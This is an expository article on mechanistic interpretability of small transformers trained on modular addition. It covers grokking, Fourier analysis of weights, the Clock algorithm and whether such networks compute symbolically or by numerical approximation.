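# Whether small transformers learn symbolic algorithms or numerical approximations of them

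## Modular addition, one-layer transformers and grokking

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and most large language models are transformers. Researchers also train very small ones, with only one or two layers, on a single arithmetic task. A patient person can work out, weight by weight, how a network that small arrives at its answers. This kind of reverse engineering is called mechanistic interpretability, and modular addition is one of the most popular tasks for it. Researchers disagree about what they have found. Some describe an exact procedure that could be written as a short program, while others describe a numerical estimate that is slightly off but close enough for the network to pick the correct whole number.

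### The task

To add two numbers modulo p, add them as usual, divide by p and keep the remainder. If the modulus p is 5, then 3 + 4 makes 7, and dividing 7 by 5 leaves 2, so the answer is 2. Clock faces work this way with p = 12: five hours after ten o'clock it is three o'clock. The experiments mostly use a prime modulus such as 97 or 113. With p = 5 the whole task fits in a small table:

| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
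|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Researchers train the network on some cells of the addition table and test it on the others. In *Grokking* (2022), the OpenAI paper that set off this line of research, Power, Burda and colleagues gave each number its own abstract symbol with no digits, so that at the start of training 37 is no more like 38 than like 5. They point out that addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication modulo p (leaving out zero) are therefore the same task for the network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. Anything a trained network represents about the order of the numbers must have come from the pattern of the table.

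### From input to answer

Later work refers most often to the network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It has one layer and adds modulo 113. It takes three tokens, a, b and "=", and gives its answer at the "=" position.

In the first step, the embedding, the network looks up a learned list of 128 numbers for each token and adds to it a second learned list that depends on whether the token is first, second or third. At this point no information has moved between the three positions.

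Attention combines information from the two inputs, a and b, at the "=" position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic job of an attention head as moving information from one token's position to another's. Each of this network's four heads gives the three positions weights that sum to 1, extracts information from the numbers at each position, blends it in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the numbers already at "=". In the trained network, "=" receives only 0.1 to 0.4% of the weight on average, so a head might blend 60% of what it extracts from a with 40% from b. Because these proportions change with a and b, attention can multiply quantities from the two inputs as well as add them.

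Next comes the MLP layer, with 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers now at the "=" position, adds a constant, and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which is max(x, 0), so 1.3 stays 1.3 and −1.3 becomes 0. The network needs a nonlinear step like this somewhere. If the score for each possible answer were simply one contribution from a plus one contribution from b, the correct answers' scores, added up over the whole table, would equal the total for the answers that are one too high. The correct answer therefore could not have the highest score in every cell.

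Finally, the network turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. Its output is the answer with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong one. For training, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, so a lead of 10 over a rival makes an answer about 22,000 times as probable. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

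The numbers at "=" can also reach the logits by a direct path around the MLP layer. When Nanda and colleagues cut that path, accuracy did not change. Each logit is therefore, to a good approximation, a weighted sum of 512 neuron outputs, which makes the final stage of the computation unusually easy to inspect.

### Lists of numbers as sums of waves

Each of the 128 embedding coordinates has a value for each of the 113 number tokens, so it is a function on the numbers 0 to 112. The weights from a given neuron to the 113 logits form another such function. After training, many of these functions rise and fall regularly when plotted, and the discrete Fourier transform is the standard way to describe this regularity.

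It rests on the fact that any function on 0 to p − 1 is a sum of waves. For odd p,

f(x) = A₀ + Σₖ [Aₖ cos(2πkx/p) + Bₖ sin(2πkx/p)], with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the wave repeats as x goes once round the p numbers. A cosine and a sine of the same frequency combine into a single cosine shifted along the x axis, and this shift is the phase. The formula has p coefficients for a list of p numbers, so it loses no information. Multiplying the list by the matching cosine entry by entry, adding up the products and multiplying by 2/p gives Aₖ. The same calculation with the matching sine gives the sine coefficient, and A₀ is the average of the list.

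Here is a case small enough to check by hand. Let p = 5 and let f be 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.2, both cosine coefficients come out as 0.4, and the sine coefficients are zero:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant, 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| frequency 1, 0.4 cos(2πx/5) | 0.400 | 0.124 | −0.324 | −0.324 | 0.124 |
| frequency 2, 0.4 cos(4πx/5) | 0.400 | −0.324 | 0.124 | 0.124 | −0.324 |
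| sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The waves agree at x = 0 and cancel everywhere else. The transform is informative because a sharp spike like this one needs every available frequency, while a list that is itself a smooth wave needs only one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network, without attention, on addition modulo 23. A single frequency dominated the weights of each of its 512 neurons, and in the neurons they plotted, a fitted cosine matched the learned values almost exactly.

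Nanda and colleagues found that the transformer's embedding made noticeable use of only six of the 56 frequencies available when p = 113. There would be no reason to expect this concentration if the weights merely stored the training examples. From such evidence they concluded that the network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Fourier analysis also works for quantities that depend on both a and b, such as a neuron's output, which can be written as a sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

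### Grokking

Networks do not learn this structure immediately. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on various tables, most of them modulo 97. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It reached almost perfect accuracy on the training cells in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the remaining cells barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this behaviour grokking.

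Grokking was a surprise because a network that fits its training data but fails on other data has, by the usual standards, overfitted, and practitioners do not expect a thousand times more training to make it generalize. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is essential to grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against using the term for every late improvement in a validation curve.

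The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues measured this on a table for composing permutations of five objects. When about 25 to 30% of the cells were available for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rise more or less together. The network failed to generalize on some operations. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it had learned nothing beyond its training cells by the end of the run, even with 95% of the table.

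Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer network on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, which is about 3,830 sums. Its weight matrices contain roughly 226,000 adjustable numbers, nearly sixty for each training example, so it had ample capacity to memorise the sums, and it did so quickly. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%. They trained with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, and their networks did not grok without this or some other form of regularisation.

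Grokking varies between runs and architectures. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five one-layer transformers on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97, changing only the random seed. All five grokked, with delays between 30,000 and 76,000 steps. Networks without attention were less reliable in some configurations, and several runs never generalised within 400,000 steps. One that generalised at step 33,000 levelled off at about 99.35% accuracy on unseen sums, or about 49 wrong answers out of 7,527. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking outside arithmetic, on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was usually weaker and required a somewhat unusual training set-up.

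Power and colleagues also found a hint of what the late change might involve. When they made a two-dimensional plot of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a ring, with each number next to the one eight greater. The network had learned this cyclic structure without being given it explicitly.

### Why these tasks became a test bed

Modular addition is appealing to study partly because the experiments run quickly on a single graphics processor. More importantly, researchers can test a model on every possible input. For p = 113 there are 113² = 12,769 inputs, which a computer can get through in moments, and the definition of the task determines the right answer to each. Researchers can't do this with language models, because nobody can list all the prompts and people disagree about what a good reply is.

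*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) uses a complete list of cases to calculate the best accuracy that any learner could expect on the hidden cells of a ten-by-ten addition table. The symbols carry no meaning of their own, so hiding an entire row leaves a learner with no evidence about that row. The accuracy ceiling was 0.71 with one row missing and 0.14 with three. None of the 144 training runs, on networks of 12,000 to 50 million weights, beat its ceiling by more than chance would allow. With a language model, by contrast, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data.

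Researchers still use this test bed. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) measures the geometry of a network's internal components, using the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues reconstructed as its reference point. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses why training on an addition table produces waves, a question the earlier work left open.

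Most of this research relies on a few basic tools. Fourier analysis of the weights and activations shows which frequencies a trained network uses. Ablation means removing or overwriting part of the network to see what its output depends on. For example, when Nanda and colleagues set the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3, compared with about 4.7 for blind guessing. Probing means training a second, simple model to predict some quantity, such as a + b, from the network's internal activations. Ootani notes that in the smallest networks, researchers can inspect every weight and neuron directly, without probes.

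Nanda and colleagues measured the finished network's average loss on the unseen sums as 0.00000024. Even if the total loss came from just one of the 8,939 unseen pairs, the network would still give that pair's correct answer a probability of 99.8%. The network therefore gets every unseen sum right by a wide margin.

The network's embeddings, attention weights, neuron outputs and logits, however, are all real numbers, mostly not round ones. A whole number appears only at the end, when the largest logit determines the answer. An exact procedure would give a perfect score, but so would an approximate one whose errors always stay smaller than the margin, so a perfect score does not show which kind the network has learned.

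## What counts as a symbolic algorithm and what counts as an approximation

A network could get a perfect score by following an exact rule, making a close enough estimate, storing the answers, or combining many rough rules. To tell these apart, researchers need definitions that imply different things about what happens inside the network.

### Four ways to produce a right answer

A symbolic algorithm moves between discrete states by fixed rules that apply to every input in the task, and it does not accumulate error. In the standard theoretical model, the Turing machine, every combination of state and input symbol has a defined action. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that anyone tracing such rules one by one can follow the value of every variable. In school addition, for example, the carry from one column to the next is exactly 0 or 1, and the same rule handles every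 column of every sum. The three-hundredth column is as reliable as the first because no small error passes along the row.

To test a network for discrete states, researchers need a way to decode its activations into states. Activations that decode to the same state should be interchangeable. For example, 2 + 3 and 112 + 6 both equal 5 modulo 113. If the network holds the sum as a discrete state, replacing the activations for one pair with those for the other should not change any later computation. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a related sign, the merging of internal states during training. It reports merging in recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, and a similar pattern in the attention weights of a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. It is still unclear how a transformer might build an algorithm from such mergers.

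A numerical approximation computes with real numbers and gets close to a target value, with an error that shrinks as resources grow. For example, the area under the curve x² between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/3. We can estimate it by dividing the interval into n equal strips and averaging the curve's height at the middle of each. One strip gives 0.25, two give 0.3125 and four give 0.3281. The error is 1/(12n²), so doubling the number of strips divides it by four. This is quadrature, the estimation of an integral by a finite weighted sum. In a neural network, the resource might be the number of neurons, the number of frequencies or the precision of the arithmetic. Researchers can test whether a network fits this description by training wider versions and measuring whether the error falls.

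A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input, and nothing in it connects 3 + 4 with 4 + 3. A table of the training examples has no answers for sums left out of training, so the network of Nanda and colleagues, which got those sums right, cannot be one. But a network might still fill in missing answers by interpolating between stored neighbours. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a two-layer transformer sees the result of applying two operations in turn to 6-bit numbers, works out which operations they were, and applies them with a new final number. Training leaves out one of the 49 possible pairs of operations entirely. When the experimenters removed the intermediate steps from training, accuracy on the missing pair roughly halved, which suggests that the network had been building its answers from steps.

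Each rule in a collection of partial heuristics covers only some inputs or only narrows down the answer. For ordinary addition, one rule might be that a number ending in 3 plus a number ending in 4 gives a sum ending in 7, and another that two numbers from 30 to 34 have a sum from 60 to 68. Together, these rules leave 67 as the only possible answer to 33 + 34. Enough such rules could cover a whole addition table without a mistake, but each new range of numbers would require more of them, whereas the school method works unchanged.

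| | Intermediate quantities | What one rule covers | Source of mistakes | Effect of more resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic algorithm | discrete | every input | a wrong rule or a fault | larger inputs fit |
| Numerical approximation | real-valued | every input | error larger than the task tolerates | the error shrinks |
| Lookup table | none needed | one input | missing or wrong entries | more inputs have entries |
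| Partial heuristics | either kind | some inputs | gaps and conflicts between rules | fewer gaps |

### Exact in which respect?

People who call a network's method exact may be referring to its outputs, its internal values or the mathematics in their explanation of it.

A network that chooses the correct answer for every pair has an exact input-output map, but this is little evidence of how it computes the answers. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes this point about human thought as well as artificial networks. A symbolic system can correctly describe the problem someone is solving even if the mechanism that solves it only approximates that system very closely.

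An intermediate quantity is exact if its value inside the network equals its value in the proposed explanation. If an explanation describes a neuron's input as a pure cosine, but the best-fitting cosine leaves 1% of the variation unexplained, that quantity is approximate, even if the network never gives a wrong answer.

The mathematical identity in an explanation is exact if it is a true equation. For example, the rule for adding angles, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, holds for all real x and y. A formula that replaces an average over a few hundred neurons with an integral is usually true only in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

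A program could add whole numbers modulo p by adding angles. It would use an exact trigonometric identity, but its sines and cosines would be slightly rounded. If it then rounded the final angle to the nearest of p positions, it would still give exactly the right answers. The program could fairly be called exact because of its identity and its answers, or approximate because of its intermediate values.

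### The half-margin argument

The margin, the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one, connects approximate quantities inside a network to exact answers at its output. For a given input, let L(c) be the logit that an ideal calculation would give to answer c, let c* be the correct answer, and let m be the ideal margin, which is positive. The network's actual logits, N(c), are slightly different. Suppose each of them is off by less than half the margin, so that |N(c) − L(c)| < m/2 for every c. Then for any wrong answer c,

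N(c*) > L(c*) − m/2 ≥ L(c) + m/2 > N(c).

The outer inequalities come from the limit on the errors, and the middle one from the definition of the margin. The correct answer still has the highest logit, so the output is exactly right. Here is an invented example for 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the correct answer is 2:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal logit | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
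| Network's logit | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Ideally, the logit for 2 is 5 and the logit for 1 is 3. Each logit is off by less than 1, so the logit for 2 is still higher, though narrowly. With errors of 1.1, the logit for 2 could fall to 3.9 while the logit for 1 rose to 4.1.

An approximation can reach perfect accuracy with finite resources. If the correct answer's exact logit exceeds every other by at least m, and a network with n neurons computes each logit with an error of at most C/n, where C is a constant, then every network with more than 2C/m neurons gets the answer right. Such a network can add whole numbers without mistakes even if it computes the underlying quantity inexactly.

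For a whole addition table, m has to be the smallest margin over all the inputs, since a single input with a small margin can produce a wrong answer. The margin also means little unless it is compared with the errors, because doubling every logit doubles both. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because adding 100 to every logit is a large error that leaves the ranking unchanged.

Choosing the highest logit removes the error because the calculation ends there. If another layer had to use the result, being on the correct side of a boundary might not be enough. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study this problem for true-or-false features in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. A flat boundary might separate the true cases from the false ones by an arbitrarily small gap, and the next MLP layer may then be unable to compute whether two such features are both true.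 They therefore use a stricter definition, which requires a weighted sum of the activations to be within a fixed error ε of 0 or 1 on every input. Features that meet this definition with a small enough ε can be used in further logical steps.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) separates the discrete model from the network in a similar way. Its method trains a neural controller, extracts a discrete model by a fixed rule, such as taking the highest-scoring option, and verifies that this model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. The guarantee covers only the extracted model, and extending it to the network requires further assumptions, such as a limit on how much the network's soft choices leak into one another. The half-margin condition serves a similar purpose for modular addition.

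### Hard cases

Real-valued activations do not disqualify a neural network from running a symbolic algorithm. The wires in a digital circuit also carry continuously varying voltages, yet hardly anyone would call a pocket calculator's addition approximate. In the classic 5-volt family of logic chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and one above 2.0 volts counts as 1. Outputs are below 0.4 volts or above 2.4 volts, so the next chip can remove up to 0.4 volts of noise. The circuit is symbolic because each gate restores the signal before passing it on.

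Without this restoration, small errors grow. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, a single neuron computing max(x + y − 1, 0) implements logical AND exactly, giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. But if two true inputs arrive as 0.99, the output is 0.98. Combining two outputs of 0.98 gives 0.96, and after six such layers the value is 0.36, which is closer to false than to true. A pair of neurons can prevent this by computing 2·max(x − 0.25, 0) − 2·max(x − 0.75, 0), which turns everything up to 0.25 into 0 and everything from 0.75 upwards into 1.

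Hänni and colleagues design networks that alternate between computing layers and error-correcting layers. Within a computing layer, the read-off error shrinks as the layer gets wider, as in a numerical approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the correction layers then use a form of rounding to recover a cleaner version of the true-or-false state. One network can therefore be approximate within each layer but symbolic from layer to layer. These are mathematical constructions, so they show that such networks are possible, not that training produces them. They also require that only a few features be active at a time, and their guarantees are for very large networks.

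Training can produce discrete logic in at least some small networks. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) studies recurrent networks that add binary numbers with a carry, using an internal state of two, three or four real numbers, and proves that the trained networks carry out the logic with zero error. Training used a special loss function with a "repulsive dead-zone", so the result does not show that ordinary training would do the same. The one-layer networks used for modular addition also have much less need to restore a signal, because they have only one MLP layer and choose the answer immediately after it. For them, whether the intermediate states are discrete is a more informative test than whether errors accumulate.

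Calling a network a symbolic algorithm for modular addition requires finding discrete states that represent something in the addition, such as a carry or a remainder. Finite-precision arithmetic is not enough. Floating-point programs store real numbers to a limited number of binary digits, so adding ten copies of 0.1 one at a time in standard double precision gives 0.9999999999999999. This is an approximation of real-number arithmetic, with accumulating error, but it is also an exact symbolic algorithm on strings of bits, since the standard fixes every bit of the result. A commenter on *distilling singular learning theory* argues along these lines that neural networks are not really continuous, especially as engineers keep reducing the precision of their arithmetic. That is true of the hardware, but by the same reasoning every weather simulation would be a symbolic algorithm too.

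A network can have such states even though it consists of weighted sums and ReLUs. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) constructs a ReLU network that adds fixed-precision numbers exactly, modulo a power of two. The network scales the fractions up to whole numbers, adds them with a binary adder and scales the result back down. Its depth and width grow at most in proportion to the number of binary places. Extra neurons let it handle longer numbers but don't make it more accurate, because its results are already exact.

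A lookup table for all 113² pairs is exact and discrete, but each entry applies to just one input. At seven bits per answer, the table takes up about 89,000 bits. The usual rule, "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more", fits on one line. Doubling the modulus would quadruple the number of table entries but hardly change the rule. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) uses this kind of compactness to separate programs that have a compressed algorithmic description from those that do not. Without a restriction like this, a network's complete list of weights would count as an algorithm. But a trained network usually handles only one modulus, so it does not directly show how its method would scale to larger ones. Researchers have to compare networks trained on different moduli, or measure how much shorter their explanation is than the table.

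A rule may also work only up to a fixed length. A 64-bit adder in a computer chip cannot hold a 65-bit number, but it still runs an algorithm, because engineers can extend it by repeating the same component. If a network has learned to add ten-digit numbers but fails on eleven digits, repeating its steps may not fix the problem, because small errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step calculation is right 99% of the time and a thousand-step calculation only 37%. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers acting as smooth interpolators cannot guarantee a uniform limit on their error as inputs get longer. The usual theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function assumes a bounded set of inputs, which addition of numbers of any length does not have. This objection does not apply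 to modular addition with a fixed p, because its inputs are bounded. "Every input in the task" then means all p² pairs, and success on them is no evidence that the network could add longer numbers.

### Programs, circuits, heuristics and limits

The program-synthesis hypothesis holds that deep learning succeeds because training in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data. Its supporters define a program as a composition of simple parts, each acting on only a few inputs, because a part that could act on every input at once could amount to a lookup table. They allow continuous values to pass between parts, as in an analogue computer. Modular addition is one of their leading examples, since a structured trigonometric method replaces memorisation as the network begins to generalise.

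Critics reply that this is close to trivial, because anyone can write a fitted curve as a program. Supporters answer that ordinary curve fitting searches a narrow family of functions chosen in advance, whereas they are describing a search through a vast range of computable functions with a preference for simple ones. They acknowledge that they still lack a precise definition of a program for continuous weights. If someone gradually changes the weights of a network that runs one program until it runs another, there is no obvious point at which the switch happens. Quadrature is also a short program made of simple parts, so the hypothesis could be correct without settling whether the network adds symbolically or by approximation.

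Others think of trained networks as Boolean circuits, built from gates that handle only true and false. On this view, training needs real numbers because it adjusts quantities smoothly, but they are inessential to the finished computation. The main evidence is that engineers can greatly reduce a network's numerical precision with little loss of performance. The half-margin argument weakens this evidence, because a numerical estimate also survives rounding if its total error stays below half the margin. A defender could correctly reply that a low-precision network is a finite circuit whatever its internal values represent, but that does not make its computation a symbolic algorithm, since a lookup table is also a finite circuit.

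The heuristics hypothesis says that networks work by combining many simple, local rules. The post *maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* defends this hypothesis but concedes that some versions are unfalsifiable, since a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce almost anything. It proposes that the heuristics should be understandable to people, which is easier to test. It also warns that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so the published evidence probably overstates how common heuristics are. In the modular-addition network, one could call each of the 512 neurons a heuristic that favours some answers over others. But if a single formula describes them all, with a different frequency and phase for each neuron, then calling them a "bag" omits that shared formula, which is the most important fact about them. Experiments on arithmetic in large language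 models give the hypothesis more support.

Explanations often replace the network's p numbers with a continuous circle. Waves of frequency k and k + p are different on the circle, but they agree on all the network's inputs because they differ by exactly x full turns at any whole number x. A formula derived for the circle can therefore be slightly wrong for the network. For example, a ReLU neuron that receives cos θ outputs max(cos θ, 0), which averages 1/π, or about 0.3183, over the full circle. Over five equally spaced points starting at θ = 0, the average is 0.3236. With 113 points, it differs from 1/π by only about 0.00001.

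An error of that size will rarely change which answer has the highest logit. Some researchers still object to building a theory of learning on the idealised circle. They criticise singular learning theory, which uses the exact shape of the loss around its lowest points to predict how networks learn. Its guarantees can fail if the idealised solution is even slightly wrong, and more training data does not close the gap between the discrete and continuous versions. Others reply that an idealised model can still make good predictions at realistic sizes. The critics accept that this is possible but want evidence in each case.

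McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, defend limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately. They leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, higher precision or less noise. Their method replaces a network's internal vectors with vectors built from symbols and their positions, such as "cats" in subject position. When they edited these symbols inside GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, its behaviour changed as intended about 90% of the time.

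The remaining 10% could mean that the researchers chose the wrong symbols, but a second result from McCoy and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They trained another network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model produces at the full stop. The network was trained only on GPT-OSS's original vectors, yet its accuracy was 0.71 on those and 0.96 on the idealised symbolic versions. This suggests that the originals already contained the symbolic structure in a noisier form. If limitivism holds for modular addition, the activations for 2 + 3 and 112 + 6 should become more alike as the relevant resource grows, without ever becoming identical.

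## The Clock algorithm: adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues describe a procedure that would be exact if the network carried it out perfectly. It adds numbers by rotating through angles, like the hour hand of a clock, so it needs no separate rule for taking the remainder. They called it Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues renamed it the Clock algorithm in 2023, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026).

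### The procedure

For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The number a then corresponds to the point at angle wa on the unit circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go once round the circle in order. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before, so the numbers fill the same 113 places in a different order. The embedding can store these coordinates for each token, so the network doesn't have to calculate sines or cosines.

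Next, the network needs the point for a + b, which it can get from the points for a and b by two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This step also reduces the sum modulo p, because subtracting p from a + b changes the angle by k full turns, which leaves the point where it was.

Finally, each possible answer c gets a score that depends on how close its own angle is to the angle of a + b:

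cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if the two angles coincide and lower otherwise. For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, which the output weights can compute. Only the middle step needs a nonlinear operation, because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, so that each place on the circle is 72° from the next. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The identities give:

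cosine of the sum: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sine of the sum: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

The point with these coordinates is at 144°, which is the place of the number 2. The scores confirm it:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(144° − 72°c) | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

### The margin with one frequency and with five

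In exact arithmetic, a single nonzero frequency always picks the right answer when p is prime. The score for a candidate c is cos(2πkd/p), where d = a + b − c is the distance between the correct answer and the candidate. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only if kd is a multiple of p, and for a prime p and a k between 1 and p − 1, that happens only if d is a multiple of p too. A single frequency can fail when the modulus is composite. With p = 12 and k = 4, for example, answers three apart get the same score.

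The correct answer's lead is tiny, however. As d runs from 1 to 112, the remainder of kd modulo 113 takes every value from 1 to 112 in some order. Some wrong answer is therefore always one place from the correct answer on the circle, and its score is lower by only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. This gap is the same at every frequency, but the closest wrong answers differ. With k = 1 they are the adjacent numbers, as in an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), where the correct answer is 13 and both 12 and 14 also score highly. With k = 14 they are the numbers eight away, since 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113.

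Adding several frequencies solves this problem because they have different close rivals. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each contributes to the score at selected distances from the correct answer, if all five have equal weight:

| Distance d | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
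| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 11 | −0.651 | −0.834 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.925 | 1.288 |
| 35 | −0.516 | 0.540 | −0.314 | 0.998 | 0.786 | 1.493 |
| 42 | 0.288 | 0.998 | 0.069 | −0.768 | −0.468 | 0.120 |
| 50 | 0.341 | −0.997 | 0.630 | −0.864 | 0.998 | 0.108 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

At each of the distances 8, 11, 35, 42 and 50, one frequency is within 0.0015 of a perfect score, but the others lower the total. The highest total among the 112 wrong answers is 2.59, at distance 16, where three of the frequencies happen to be high together. The margin is therefore about 2.41, and it is the same for every pair of inputs because the scores depend only on d. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 and 53.

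The wider margin lets the network use much smaller weights. To get a lead of 10 from a single frequency, it would have to multiply its wave by about 6,500. With these five frequencies, multiplying each wave by a little over 4 is enough. He et al. measured the same effect in their attention-free network for p = 23, using 128 neurons at a fixed scale and varying only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven.

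### Evidence from the trained network

The most direct evidence comes from the weights that connect the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the network runs the Clock algorithm with five frequencies, these weights should consist of ten waves over the possible answers, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues subtracted those ten waves, and the remainder was less than 0.55% the size of the original matrix.

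Each of the ten waves comes with a particular weighted sum of the neurons, which should equal the cosine or sine of w(a + b), up to a constant factor. To test this, they wrote each sum as products of waves in a and b. For the cosines, the identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign:

| Frequency | Coefficient of cos(wa)cos(wb) | Coefficient of sin(wa)sin(wb) | Variance explained by a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) |
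|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% |

Variance explained is the share of a quantity's variation that a formula accounts for. The sines fit about equally well, at 93.5 to 98.2%. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explains 95% of the variance in the logits. That is a lot for a formula with five adjustable numbers, because the 113² inputs produce about 1.4 million logits.

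A good fit could still miss whatever the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosine and sine of w(a + b) in each neuron | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
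| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosine terms | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums of neurons | 5.27 |

Removing the ten sums made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing nearly everything else improved it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably. The result held in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Each used three or four frequencies, which varied from run to run (one used 40, 44 and 53). Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

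The improvements are good evidence that the network's correct answers come from the Clock terms. They also show that the formula simplifies the network rather than describing it exactly. An exact description would leave the loss unchanged, but this one cuts it by about 80%.

### What is exact, what is fitted and what is missing

The trigonometric identities are exact, so in an ideal Clock the correct answer gets the highest score. An ideal Clock would also pass the test for discrete states. Its coordinates are real numbers, but for each frequency a + b can land on only 113 points, one for each remainder. For example, 2 + 3 and 112 + 6 land on exactly the same point.

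The trained network's coefficients match the ideal formula only approximately. At frequency 52, for example, the two coefficients that should be equal are 60.5 and 65.5, and across the ten sums the formula leaves 2 to 7% of the variance unexplained. Pairs with the same remainder therefore land close together but not at the same point. If the five waves had equal weight, an unexplained 5% of the variance in the logits would correspond to a typical error of about 0.36 per logit, well below the half-margin of 1.2. A few of the 1.4 million logits could still have much larger errors, and ruling that out requires checking every input or proving a bound on the worst error.

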